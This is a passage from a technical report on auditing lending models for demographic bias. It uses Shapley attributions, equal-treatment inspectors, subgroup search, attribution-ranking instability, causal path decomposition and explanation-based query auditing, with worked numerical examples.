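The other package, nobias, has more downloads (20,833, according to pepy.tech) but rougher documentation. Its reference page contains a to-do note, an example that imports from a package with a different name, and a list of commands that doesn't match the tutorial's. The worked examples in both packages report an AUC without testing whether it is significantly above 0.5. An auditor may do better to write the few dozen lines of code needed, using maintained libraries: SHAP for the attributions, scikit-learn for the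 inspector and SciPy for the Brunner–Munzel test.

### Equal treatment implies parity

The link between the two standards rests on the additivity of Shapley values. Let $c$ be the average output over the background data, $S_j(X)$ the attribution of feature $j$ for a random applicant $X$, and $Z$ the protected attribute. Suppose that equal treatment holds, so the attributions have the same joint distribution in both groups. Then for any cut-off $t$,

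$$P\bigl(f(X) > t \mid Z=0\bigr) = P\Bigl(\sum_j S_j(X) > t - c \,\Big|\, Z=0\Bigr)$$

$$= P\Bigl(\sum_j S_j(X) > t - c \,\Big|\, Z=1\Bigr) = P\bigl(f(X) > t \mid Z=1\bigr)$$

The first and last steps use additivity. The middle step uses equal treatment, because if the attributions don't differ between groups, their sum can't either. Selection rates are therefore the same across groups at every cut-off, which is demographic parity in the strict sense.

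The proof holds whether the auditor explains probabilities or log-odds, because both put applicants in the same order. Explaining the yes/no decision gives a weaker guarantee that covers only the cut-off in use. The proof also requires attributions that add up to the output. Mougan and colleagues suggest LIME as an alternative to Shapley values and got similar, though less stable, results with it in simulations. But LIME's coefficients lack this additive property, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

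The proof also implies that a model with a parity gap always fails equal treatment. An auditor who has already established the bank's 9-point gap therefore knows the correct result of the inspector's test before running it. When the outputs look equal, the test can still show whether the groups differ. Otherwise, it is useful only for the sixth step, finding the features.

A model can satisfy parity even when its explanations differ between groups. Mougan and colleagues show this with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$, on data where the two features' distributions are swapped between the groups. The first feature's attribution averages −2 in one group and +2 in the other, and the second feature's averages are reversed. If the features vary independently within each group with a standard deviation of 1, an inspector that subtracts one attribution from the other has an AUC above 0.999, while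 a classifier given only the model's scores has an AUC of 0.5.

### What the AUC measures

In a linear model, the attribution of feature $j$ is $\beta_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\beta_j$ and $\mu_j$ are constants, so anyone who knows the attribution can work out the input as long as $\beta_j$ isn't zero. The attributions therefore contain exactly as much information about an applicant's sex as the inputs that the model uses. A linear model meets the standard of equal treatment only if those inputs, taken together, are independent of sex, so it fails if even one of them is distributed differently for men and women.

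The size of the coefficient drops out of this argument. Take a model whose only feature has a mean one unit higher for men than for women, with a variance of 1 within each group and equal numbers of each. The difference between a random man's value and a random woman's has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so, for normally distributed values, the AUC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.76$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Multiplying every value by 0.1 changes nobody's rank:

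| Coefficient | Gap in average score | Inspector's AUC | Inspector's weight on the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 2 |

When a model has more than one feature, the inspector's AUC can stay the same while the gap in selection rates changes. Ignoring the size of the coefficient is defensible only with a single feature, because a bank that divided all its scores by ten would also divide its cut-off by ten and approve the same people. Suppose a second feature has a coefficient of 1, a variance of 1 and no relation to sex or to the first feature, and the bank approves everyone above the middle of the score range. The gap in selection rates is about 28 percentage points if the first feature has a coefficient of 1, and 4 points if it has a coefficient of 0.1. The best possible inspector ignores the second feature and has an AUC of 0.76 in both cases.

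The extreme case is a model that uses sex directly. Suppose the bank's linear formula takes a thousandth of a point off every woman's score. The attribution of sex then has one value for all women and another for all men, so an inspector can reach an AUC of 1, although the deduction would hardly ever change a decision. An AUC of 1 is the right result for a test of whether the model uses sex at all, but it is useless as a measure of how unequal the model is.

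The inspector does filter out differences in inputs that the model ignores. An interventional attribution is zero for an unused feature, so the inspector cannot use that feature to tell groups apart, whereas a classifier trained on the raw inputs would raise a false alarm, as it did in Mougan and colleagues' simulations. The observational variant loses part of this advantage. In the earlier example of a model that outputs income, rent, a correlated but unused feature, received an attribution of 0.4 times its value. An inspector could use that attribution to tell men from women who have the same income but pay different rents, although the model treats them identically. Even the interventional variant fully filters out a feature only if the model's coefficient for it is exactly zero, which almost never happens when coefficients are estimated from data.

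The AUC also depends on how accurately the auditor computes the attributions. The method that needs only 11 queries per applicant is accurate enough for average contributions, but the inspector uses each applicant's attributions separately, so the errors don't cancel. In the one-feature model, they would lower the AUC from 0.76 to 0.68. Two auditors of the same bank can report different AUCs just because one used more queries.

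### Ranking features by the inspector's weights

In the sixth step the auditor wants to know which features to blame. Mougan and colleagues propose reading the answer from the weights of a linear inspector. For a linear model with independent features, they derive the weight on feature $j$ as

$$\psi_j \approx \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\beta_j X_j, Z)}{\mathrm{var}(\beta_j X_j)} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X_j, Z)}{\beta_j\,\mathrm{var}(X_j)}$$

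The weight is zero for a feature unrelated to sex, as it should be. They conclude that the weights show which features contribute to the dependence between explanations and the protected attribute, and how much each contributes. The formula supports the claim about which features contribute, but the claim about how much is doubtful because $\beta_j$ is in the denominator, so a feature gets more weight the less the model relies on it.

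In the one-feature model, the feature's covariance with sex is 0.25 and its total variance is 1.25, of which 1 is within the groups and 0.25 is between them. The inspector's weight is 0.2 when the coefficient is 1, but rises to 2 when the coefficient is 0.1, because the inspector must multiply smaller attributions by a larger number to get the same information.

Suppose one model uses both features, with coefficients of 1 and 0.1. Each feature is one unit higher on average for men, and the two are independent within each sex. The first feature contributes 1 to the score gap and the second contributes 0.1, for a total of 1.1. An inspector fitted by least squares has weights of about 0.17 on the first and 1.67 on the second. An auditor who ranked the features by weight would therefore tell the bank to look first at the second feature, which accounts for only 9% of the gap.

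Mougan and colleagues checked the weights in simulations that could not have revealed this problem, because they built the outcome from features with equal coefficients. In their census analysis, they refit the inspector on resampled data and measured how far each weight's distribution was from its distribution under shuffled group labels. Shuffling shows how large a weight can be by chance, but the distance is in the same units as the weight, so the distance also grows as the model uses the feature less.

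#### What regularisation changes

Many inspectors are regularised, meaning that the training procedure penalises large weights. Scikit-learn's logistic regression does this by default, and Mougan and colleagues used the library's default settings. The effect is easiest to calculate for ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus $\alpha$ times the squared weight. With $n$ applicants in the inspector's training data and a single attribution $S$,

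$$\psi = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(S, Z)}{\mathrm{var}(S) + \alpha/n}$$

The penalty matters most for features with small attributions, since their variance is small beside $\alpha/n$. With $\alpha$ set to 125, the two one-feature models give these weights:

| Applicants in training data | Weight when coefficient is 1 | Weight when coefficient is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
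| 10,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The order reverses between the first row and the last, even though the models and populations are the same. An auditor who collected more data without adjusting the penalty could blame a different feature.

When the penalty is very heavy, the variance hardly matters, and the weight becomes proportional to the covariance between the attribution and sex. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, that covariance is a quarter of the difference between the two groups' average attributions, and this difference is Lundberg's measure of a feature's contribution. The same holds with several features. So an auditor who penalised the inspector heavily enough would get the same ranking as by subtracting the averages, which is simpler.

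The penalty can also change the AUC. In the model with coefficients of 1 and 0.1, an unpenalised inspector uses both features equally well and has an AUC of 0.84. A heavily penalised inspector gives almost no weight to the second feature and has an AUC of 0.76. Regularisation brings the test closer to how the model uses its inputs, but the result then depends on a setting that audit reports may not mention.

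nobias' *Equal Treatment Inspector* tutorial avoids raw weights. It computes Shapley values a second time, for the inspector itself, to show how much each of the original attributions moves the inspector's guess. For a linear inspector this multiplies the weight by the size of the attribution, so the coefficient cancels and the reversal disappears. Decision trees, which only compare each attribution with a threshold, don't have the scale problem in the first place. But in the example the two features would then tie, because they are equally good clues to an applicant's sex, while one contributes ten times as much to the gap as the other.

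The two methods complement each other. A high AUC for the inspector alongside near-parity in the scores may mean that large contributions offset each other, as in the swapped example, or that the model makes slight use of one feature that differs between the sexes. The AUC can't distinguish these cases, but Lundberg's contributions are 4 and −4 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

### The case for a stricter standard

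A model can approve men and women at the same rates and still disadvantage individual women, which is the best argument for a standard that such a model can fail. A bank could close its parity gap by adding points for something more common among women, such as an account with no overdrafts, while keeping a heavy penalty for short job tenure, which hits women who took career breaks. The selection rates would match, but a woman who had taken a career break and had once been overdrawn would still lose out, even though other women had gained. Ferrara similarly argues that a model can favour a group through one feature and disfavour it through another until the two biases cancel in the predictions.

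Mougan and colleagues use the example of blind review at a scientific conference with authors from Germany and the United Kingdom. Acceptance rates might be equal by chance even if the procedure were biased against one country. Equal treatment would also require that the features behind each decision contribute in similar ways for papers from both countries. They prefer equal treatment to equal opportunity, which they think could lead to quotas or overcorrection. Like demographic parity, equal treatment needs no true labels.

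The word "treating" is the weak point in Ferrara's claim that an inspector that beats chance "proves that the model is treating groups differently". In the linear examples above, the model applies the same coefficients to everybody, and the inspector succeeds because the applicants differ. Suppose that British authors submit more theoretical papers and that reviewers reward theory. The contributions would then differ by country even if no reviewer knew where any author came from.

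The researchers acknowledge that when a group is structurally disadvantaged, their measure registers the disadvantage through every feature that serves as a proxy, and they present this as an improvement on deleting the protected attribute. This is a reasonable goal for an audit, but it is hard to reconcile with the liberal tradition they appeal to. In a country where men earn more than women, a bank that applied the same rule to everyone would fail their test if the rule used income at all.

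They also concede that the standard is very strict and hard to meet in practice, and they suggest comparing AUCs between pairs of groups instead of expecting a model to pass. This comparison has to account for the scale problem. If the AUC is 0.80 for one pair and 0.60 for another, the inputs the model uses separate the first pair better, but the parity gap could still be wider for the second.

### Searching for subgroups with unusual attributions

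To use the inspector, the auditor must name the two groups in advance. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) instead search for a subgroup and a feature that matters much more, or much less, in that subgroup than in the data as a whole. They are motivated by an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which bright students from the majority tend to study finance and bright students from a minority tend to study mathematics. A classifier that selects finance students will find most of the bright students but miss those in the minority.

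Their measure, the average feature importance disparity, is the absolute difference between a feature's average attribution in the subgroup and its average over everyone:

$$\left|\,\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{x} g(x)\,S_j(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} S_j(x)\,\right|$$

Here $g(x)$ is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which person $x$ belongs to the subgroup, so someone with parents of two races can count half towards each. $|g|$ is the sum of those degrees. With Shapley values, the disparity is the size of Lundberg's contribution with the whole population as the comparison group, so it is sensitive to scale, unlike the inspector. In the one-feature model, the disparity for men is 0.5 when the coefficient is 1 and 0.05 when it is 0.1.

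The hard part is finding the subgroup with the largest disparity, which is intractable in the worst case. Ten yes/no characteristics, each of which a subgroup can require, exclude or ignore, give 59,049 possible subgroups, and continuous characteristics such as age add more. Chang and colleagues treat the search as a game between two algorithms. One proposes the subgroup with the largest disparity, and the other raises a penalty whenever the proposals are too small or too large. They prove that the game gets close to the largest achievable disparity in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially, provided that the first algorithm can solve an ordinary classification problem in each round. In practice, they keep the subgroup of acceptable size with the largest disparity from all the rounds.

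They ran the search on four public datasets, covering pupils' grades, criminal defendants in the United States, a bank's marketing campaign and US census records. They defined subgroups by characteristics such as race, sex, age and marital status, and looked for ones containing between 1% and 25% of people. They measured importance with SHAP, LIME, gradients and regression coefficients. They calculated every disparity on data that the search had not used, which guards against subgroups that stand out by chance. However, the pupil dataset covers only a few hundred children, so a subgroup of 1% contains no more than a handful.

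On census data, Chang and colleagues report that age was on average 225 times more important in one subgroup than in the whole population, according to LIME. Age had an average attribution of −0.11 in the subgroup and −0.0007 overall. Positive and negative attributions tend to cancel over a whole population, which can bring the denominator close to zero and inflate the ratio. The differences between the averages are more informative. With SHAP, education had an average attribution of 0.15 in a subgroup defined mainly by being Asian American, compared with 0.023 overall, when a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000.

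Chang and colleagues then checked whether such subgroups also had unequal outcomes. In all seven cases they report, the share of people with a positive prediction differed from the overall share by 11 to 37 percentage points. That is a substantial association, but small subgroups defined by race or marital status may differ from the average by that much anyway, and they don't report the gaps for subgroups of similar size picked without regard to attributions. They also searched in the opposite direction, looking for subgroups with unusual rates of false positives and then measuring the attributions. These subgroups had attribution disparities too, but smaller ones. On the defendants' data, for instance, the disparity for age with SHAP was 0.06, compared with 0.4 in the subgroup that their own method found.

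Defining subgroups by combinations of characteristics made a clear difference in about half the cases. In the others, subgroups defined by a single characteristic did about as well, so an auditor with a small sample loses little by starting with those.

An auditor who finds that explanations differ between groups might train a separate model for the affected group or remove the feature involved. In one model that predicted reoffending within two years, the number of prior offences mattered more for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. Accuracy for this subgroup was about 1% lower than overall, and the false positive rate was about 1% higher. Training a separate model for the subgroup raised its accuracy by 7% and cut false positives by 7.5%. A lender could hardly do the same, because it would mean scoring people with different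 models according to race and sex. Removing prior offences from the model narrowed the disparity moderately but noticeably reduced accuracy.

As a third response, Chang and colleagues suggest investigating whether the police treat these men differently, which would mean that the count of prior offences measures policing as well as behaviour. They warn that a disparity may come partly from an ordinary correlation between the feature and the characteristics that define the subgroup. In a linear model, this correlation is the only source, because every person's attribution uses the same coefficient and the averages differ only because the inputs do. Dwork's example involves more than a difference in inputs, since studying finance predicts ability in one group but not the other. Of the measures Chang and colleagues tried, only the regression coefficients, estimated separately for the subgroup,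 can detect this directly, and an auditor needs to know the true outcomes to estimate them.

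## What can be proved about attributions and parity

Feature contributions add up to the gap in the output they decompose, and a model that meets the equal-treatment standard also satisfies demographic parity. An auditor cannot use either guarantee to determine which features to blame, and most of the proofs about blame show limits on how it can be assigned.

### When sex has an attribution of zero

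If a model takes sex as an input, an auditor might just check the attribution of sex. Mougan and colleagues prove that this works under strict conditions: the model is linear, both sexes appear in the data, and all the inputs, including sex, are statistically independent of one another. Sex then has zero attribution for every applicant if and only if the scores are independent of sex, which is equivalent to the model meeting the equal-treatment standard.

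With independent features, the attribution to sex is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the mean, in both the interventional and observational variants. This can be zero for everyone only if the coefficient is zero. The score then depends only on features independent of sex, so parity holds. If the coefficient isn't zero, the women's scores have the same distribution as the men's but shifted up or down, so parity fails.

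The independence condition does most of the work, because it rules out proxies. A bank whose applicants' occupations, incomes and working hours had nothing to do with their sex could have a gap only by using sex directly. Real applicants are not like that, and Mougan and colleagues show with a small example how the result then breaks down. A feature $X_1$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the protected attribute is its square, $Z = X_1^2$. The model is linear in $X_1$ and ignores $Z$. If the score is simply $X_1$, the two groups look like this:

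| Group | Scores (half the group each) | Average score | Share above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z = 1$ | −1 and 1 | 0 | 0% |
| $Z = 4$ | −2 and 2 | 0 | 50% |

The interventional attribution of $Z$ is zero, as it is for any feature the model does not use. The observational attribution is half the average of $X_1$ among people with the same $Z$, which is also zero because positive and negative values cancel. Yet a bank that approved people with scores above 1.5 would have a parity gap of 50 percentage points.

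The observational variant can often expose a proxy, but it uses average outputs, so it misses the difference between these two groups, which is only in spread. It does better if the auditor explains the decision instead of the score. Knowing $Z$ then raises the expected approval rate from 25% to 50% for one group and lowers it to zero for the other, and $Z$ gets an attribution of +0.125 or −0.125.

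A non-zero attribution to sex doesn't prove that there is a gap either, because another feature can offset it. A model that adds 0.10 to every woman's score satisfies parity if women's lower incomes reduce their scores by exactly 0.10.

### Two features with the same information

A different problem arises when two inputs are almost copies of each other. Suppose a lender records the income an applicant declares and the income on the applicant's tax return, both in tens of thousands of dollars. The two figures are nearly equal for most people, and women average 1 lower on both. Two banks train linear models on the same records:

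| | Coefficient, declared | Coefficient, tax return | Contribution, declared | Contribution, tax return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Bank B | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

The two banks' scores differ by only 0.008 for an applicant whose declared income and tax-return income are a thousand dollars apart. The banks have identical parity gaps, but an auditor would attribute the gap to declared income at Bank A and mainly to the tax return at Bank B.

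Features like these are collinear, meaning that their correlation is so strong that a model can use either in place of the other. Past loans contain little information about how to divide the credit between them. In a linear regression on $n$ applicants, with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, the estimated coefficients satisfy

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1 - \hat\beta_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_1 + \hat\beta_2) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1+\rho)}$$

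At a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference is about 14 times that of the sum. The data can therefore determine the two features' combined contribution quite precisely while the estimated split between them is largely due to chance.

### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this difficulty into a theorem about rankings of features. They consider three requirements:

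- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it puts one of any two features above the other, with no ties.

The theorem has one assumption, called the Rashomon property: for any two features in a correlated group, the training procedure can produce two models that order them in opposite ways. The models of Banks A and B are such a pair. A complete ranking must put one kind of income first, say declared income. If the ranking is stable, it also puts declared income first for Bank B, where the tax return has the larger attribution, so it is not faithful to Bank B's model. If the ranking puts the tax return first instead, it is not faithful to Bank A's model. Therefore, no ranking can be complete,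 stable and faithful at once.

Caraker and colleagues measure importance by the average absolute Shapley value, but the argument depends only on the order of the values, so it applies equally to contributions to a parity gap. The argument also nearly restates its assumption, since a single ranking used for every model can't match two models that order the features differently. Its practical importance depends on how often such models occur.

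If the data are exactly symmetric in two features, swapping the features' roles in any model produces an equally accurate model with the attributions exchanged. A randomised training procedure that treats the features alike then produces each order of importance half the time. The order of two correlated features is unstable only if their importance is also similar. In 32,581 loans from Lending Club, the researchers found three correlated pairs of features, with correlations of up to 0.86, and none had an unstable order. In the most correlated pair, the applicant's age contributed three times as much as the length of the credit history.

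#### The fairness-audit theorem

An auditor might examine one model and flag a proxy for a protected attribute if its attribution is larger than that of a feature that isn't a proxy. If the two features are collinear and have similar average importance over training runs, then by a corollary from Caraker and colleagues, the chance of flagging the proxy is one half, apart from an error term for non-normal attributions. Audits of two separately trained models would then contradict each other half the time. The researchers' example is a credit model in which zip code, a proxy for race, is correlated with income bracket.

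The chance is exactly one half only if the two features are equally important on average. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in their average importance and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference from one training run to the next. For normally distributed attributions, the researchers give the probability of the less common order as $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, which leads to these figures:

| $\Delta/\sigma$ | Models with the less common order | Chance that two models disagree |
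|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 43% |
| 1 | 16% | 27% |
| 1.96 | 2.5% | 5% |

The theorem's condition for similar importance is looser than its conclusion. With one model and the cut-off of 1.96 that the researchers use elsewhere, every row of the table meets the condition, including the last, where audits would almost always agree. The formula also overstates the problem for the most evenly matched features. Among 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets, it predicted an average of 40% for pairs with a ratio below 0.5, but the observed figure was 18%. An audit of this kind is at worst as unreliable as a coin flip, and for many correlated pairs it is much more reliable.

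#### What the computer checked

The researchers verified their theory, including the fairness-audit theorem, in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The core impossibility result needs no axioms beyond the Rashomon property, but the quantitative results need more. One bound on how unevenly a model divides credit depends on nine axioms, and the full set of results, including the convergence of the proposed remedy, depends on sixteen.

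Lean confirms that the results follow from the axioms, but only experiments can show whether the axioms describe real models. Several axioms concern gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They imply that if two features are correlated, the one the model picks first receives $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the attribution of the other, or about 10 times at a correlation of 0.95. When Caraker and colleagues trained such models at that correlation and counted how often the trees used each feature, they found ratios between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on the depth of the trees, so the first feature does get extra credit, but far less than the formula predicts. They describe the quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

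### How often the order changes

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets from the OpenML CC-18 benchmark suite and the scikit-learn library. For each dataset, they trained 20 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds and examined every pair of features with a correlation stronger than 0.5. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair, three or more of the 20 models ordered the two features differently from the majority.

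By this standard, 52 of the datasets, or 68%, were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. The researchers regard 68% as a lower bound, because if 10% of all models departed from a pair's usual order, a sample of 20 would miss that pair about two times in three. However, a single pair is enough to classify a dataset as unstable, so pairs that cross the threshold by chance raise the figure. The researchers calculate that a pair has a 7.5% chance of doing so if only 5% of models depart from its usual order. If a dataset had 20 such pairs and they varied independently, at least one would cross the threshold 79% of the time. These chance crossings probably explain some of the difference between datasets with few features and those with many.

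The survey also didn't involve protected attributes, so it can't show how often instability shifts attribution to or from a proxy. In the researchers' separate simulation of 10,000 loan applications, 43% of rejected applicants would receive a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used. The most common switch was between salary and bonus. An applicant might care about that difference, but an auditor looking for the source of a parity gap could reasonably treat both as income.

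### Averaging over retrained models

The proposed remedy, called DASH, is to train about 25 models with different seeds and average each feature's attribution over them. Random differences between training runs then tend to cancel. To get the order of two features right 95% of the time, the number of models should be at least

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

When $\Delta/\sigma = 0.5$, this is 11 models. $M$ grows without limit as the two features become equally important, because equally important features have no true order. Averaging then shrinks the difference between them and the auditor has to declare a tie, so the ranking is more stable but no longer complete.

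In one simulation, averaging 25 models reduced how often correlated features changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. Some features in real data need more models. In data on Taiwanese credit card customers, two months' bills with a correlation of 0.95 still changed order 16% of the time after averaging. In a standard dataset of breast tumour measurements, the rate for perimeter and area fell only from 45% with one model to 30% with 25. It reached zero with 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so every average of 50 presumably used the same ones. By their formula, about 120 models are needed.

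An outside auditor can rarely use the remedy because it requires the bank's training data and procedure. Even with the bank's cooperation, the result describes 25 models that the bank does not use. If half of them resembled Bank A's model and half Bank B's, the average contributions would be −0.06 for declared income and −0.04 for the tax return, which are wrong for both banks.

### What this means for one deployed model

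The impossibility doesn't arise for a single fixed model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed procedure with a fixed seed produces a reproducible ranking. The contributions of −0.10 and 0.00 are correct for Bank A because its scores depend on declared income and not on the tax return. An auditor can report which inputs this model uses without any retraining.

Instability becomes a problem when the auditor draws a wider conclusion about the lender. If Bank A retrains every quarter, the auditor could blame different features in consecutive audits even though the bank's policy, approval rates and parity gap have hardly changed. A bank could also exploit the instability by retraining until zip code ranks low and then deploying that version, even though the parity gap remains.

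Reporting collinear features as a group avoids much of this problem. The two income measures together contribute −0.10 at both banks, whichever one each model uses. Caraker and colleagues also recommend reporting a correlated group's total importance, with a warning that the split within the group is unstable.

The observational variant gives a similar result without any grouping. If the two measures have the same spread and a correlation of 0.99, and the data are normally distributed, each contributes about −0.05 at both banks. The order still differs between the banks, but the two contributions are within about a thousandth of each other. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility also holds for observational attributions when two features have equal causal effects and matching positions in the causal structure. That theorem concerns rankings, so it matters much less for an audit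 that reports the sizes of contributions along with their order. With observational attributions, however, the auditor can no longer tell which of the two inputs the model uses.

A block is also less helpful when its features call for different judgements. A lender may be able to defend using income but not zip code, so the auditor most needs to know their separate contributions, which a combined figure would leave out. In Caraker and colleagues' example, the correlation between the two is 0.6 to 0.8, low enough that many applicants with similar incomes live in different areas. The auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in zip code and see whether the decisions change.

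### Attributions and causes

Such a test shows how the model responds to an input. Neither the test nor an attribution can show why men and women differ on that input, or how the gap would change if their circumstances did. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, argue that unfairness in a model's explanations depends on what would happen to the same person in a different group. Each person appears in the data in only one group, so answering that question requires a constructed counterpart, a match with someone similar, or knowledge of the causal relationships.

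Popoola and Sheppard go further and call post-hoc methods "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". They argue this using a model that behaves fairly on the auditor's queries and unfairly on real applicants. Such deception is a serious risk if a bank can recognise an audit, but the causal problem remains even when the bank is honest.

FACTS, the path-based method mentioned earlier, is one response to the causal problem. The method, from *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021), starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. It lists every path from the protected attribute to the prediction that can carry a statistical association, which rules out any path with two arrows pointing into the same variable. The list includes paths that begin with an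 arrow into the protected attribute, which earlier path methods left out.

The program then treats the paths as players in a Shapley calculation. To find the value of a set of paths, it sends the applicant's actual sex along those paths and a randomly drawn sex along the others. It recalculates each feature with that feature's regression equation and feeds the results to the model. Each path's contribution is the difference between the two groups' average attributions for that path, and in theory the contributions add up to the parity gap.

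Suppose a score adds 0.06 for each unit of income and 0.08 for each unit of savings. Women have on average 1 unit less income than men and 0.75 units less savings, so each feature contributes −0.06 to a gap of −0.12 in the average score. Suppose also that income affects savings, with each extra unit of income raising savings by half a unit, and that women have 0.25 units less savings than men with the same income. The first column of figures below divides the gap under this assumption, and the second column divides it on the assumption that savings affect income instead.

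| Path from sex to score | If income affects savings | If savings affect income |
|---|---|---|
| Through income only | −0.060 | −0.015 |
| Through savings only | −0.020 | −0.060 |
| Through both | −0.040 | −0.045 |
| Total | −0.120 | −0.120 |

In the first case, giving women the same incomes as men would remove 0.10 of the gap, although income's own contribution is only 0.06. In the second, equalising savings would remove 0.105. If the data are normally distributed, with a variance of 1 in income within each sex and 0.25 in savings at a given income, both graphs fit equally well. More queries or more applicants could not show which graph is right, so the auditor needs outside knowledge, such as the order in which people acquire income and savings.

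Pan and colleagues accept graphs in which the direction of some arrows is unknown. Where this would make paths contradict one another, they merge the affected features into a group, which in this example would contribute the full −0.12. They also assume that each feature's unexplained variation is independent of the variables that precede it, which an unrecorded common cause would violate. Finally, they assume faithfulness, which excludes data in which paths cancel exactly. A bank that tuned its model until two paths offset each other would violate this assumption.

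FACTS adds useful detail when the causal graph is sound. Pan and colleagues studied a model that predicted 15-year survival for 14,704 people in an American health and nutrition survey, and whose predictions differed between white and non-white people. Dividing this gap feature by feature attributed 0.0099 to sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. FACTS assigned 0.0060 to the path from race through the blood test alone and 0.0031 to a path that first passed through poverty and eligibility for food programmes. About a third of the blood test's role in the gap would therefore reflect economic status.

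On artificial data with a known graph, the estimated path contributions were off by 6% to 10%. The true graphs for the real datasets are unknown, so Pan and colleagues took graphs from earlier research or built them with a search algorithm and domain knowledge. On census and criminal justice data, the contributions added up to within 6% to 15% of the actual gap. This only weakly supports the graphs, since two opposite graphs can produce the same total.

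### When explanations save queries

Explanations can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) study an auditor who queries the model's owner and receives an explanation with each answer. They assume that the owner is truthful and that the auditor knows the type of model. The auditor tests for feature sensitivity, meaning that changing one feature alone can change the decision. This differs from demographic parity, since proxies can produce a parity gap even in a classifier that is insensitive to sex.

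Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of applications that differ only in the feature of interest. If 1% of such pairs receive different decisions, 299 pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one. In general, let $\varepsilon$ be the share of pairs that the auditor wants to be able to detect and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of missing them. The worst-case requirements, apart from constant factors, are:

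| Model | Explanation | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None, random pairs | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ |
| Linear with $d$ features | Counterfactual | 1 |
| Linear with $d$ features | Anchor | $d\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$ |
| Decision tree | Decision path | Number of nodes in the tree |

A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that would receive the opposite decision. In a linear classifier, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, so each feature changes in proportion to its weight. If the nearest approved version of a refused application has 0.6 more units of income, 0.3 more years in the job and the same value for a third feature, the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 0, so this single explanation shows that the classifier ignores the third feature. The counterfactual would change only declared income at Bank A, while at Bank B it would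 change the tax return figure four times as much as declared income.

This geometry would also help with a parity audit. The counterfactual lies on the boundary between approval and refusal, and that point together with the weights determines the whole linear classifier. With one query, the auditor could work out the decisions for all 1,000 applicants and measure the parity gap directly. The calculation requires features that can vary continuously and the nearest possible counterfactual. It would not work if the bank limited its counterfactuals to realistic applications or examples from its training data. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that learning the model this way conflicts with keeping it confidential, and they suggest cryptographic proofs as a possible solution.

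An anchor is a range of feature values, containing the applicant's own, within which all or nearly all inputs receive the same decision. In the worst case, anchors don't help an auditor of a linear classifier, because the range may extend only away from the decision boundary. If a bank approves someone earning 60 thousand dollars and explains that it would approve anyone earning between 60 and 90 thousand, the auditor still doesn't know how low an income the bank would accept. Typical anchors extend in more useful directions. In an experiment on census data, they let the auditor estimate a linear model's weights with less than half the queries.

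Decision paths also require far fewer queries on average than in the worst case. Each path lists the tests that an application passed through in the tree, and the auditor alters the application to explore other branches. On census data, with a tree of 1,158 nodes, Yadav and colleagues needed an average of 10 queries to find that the model used gender, compared with 160 for random testing. On credit default data, the averages were 54 and 905 for their deepest tree. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the explanations, because the method stops as soon as the feature appears in a path, and a tree can test a feature and still reach the same decision on both branches. These trees also all used the feature. To establish that a tree never uses it, the auditor may have to explore every branch.

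The savings come from information the owner supplies about the model's internals. Shapley values that an auditor calculates from the model's outputs contain no information beyond those outputs.

An owner who supplies explanations can also falsify them. Checking a claimed anchor to within one percentage point with 95% confidence could take about 18,000 samples, far more than the 299 pairs needed to find a 1% sensitivity by random testing. If the owner is likely to lie, Yadav and colleagues advise auditing without anchors. A counterfactual that doesn't reverse the decision is easy to expose as false, but confirming that no closer counterfactual exists can be computationally hard.

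## Simulations in which the source of bias is known

An auditor of a real bank can check that the feature contributions add up to the demographic parity gap, but not that they identify the right features, because the true source of the gap is unknown. In a simulation, the researcher writes the program that generates the applicants, adds a known source of bias and checks whether the explanation identifies it. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) argues for using artificial data to catch failures in explanation methods before they are used in the real world, especially in methods meant to recognise biased predictions.

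### A simulated lender

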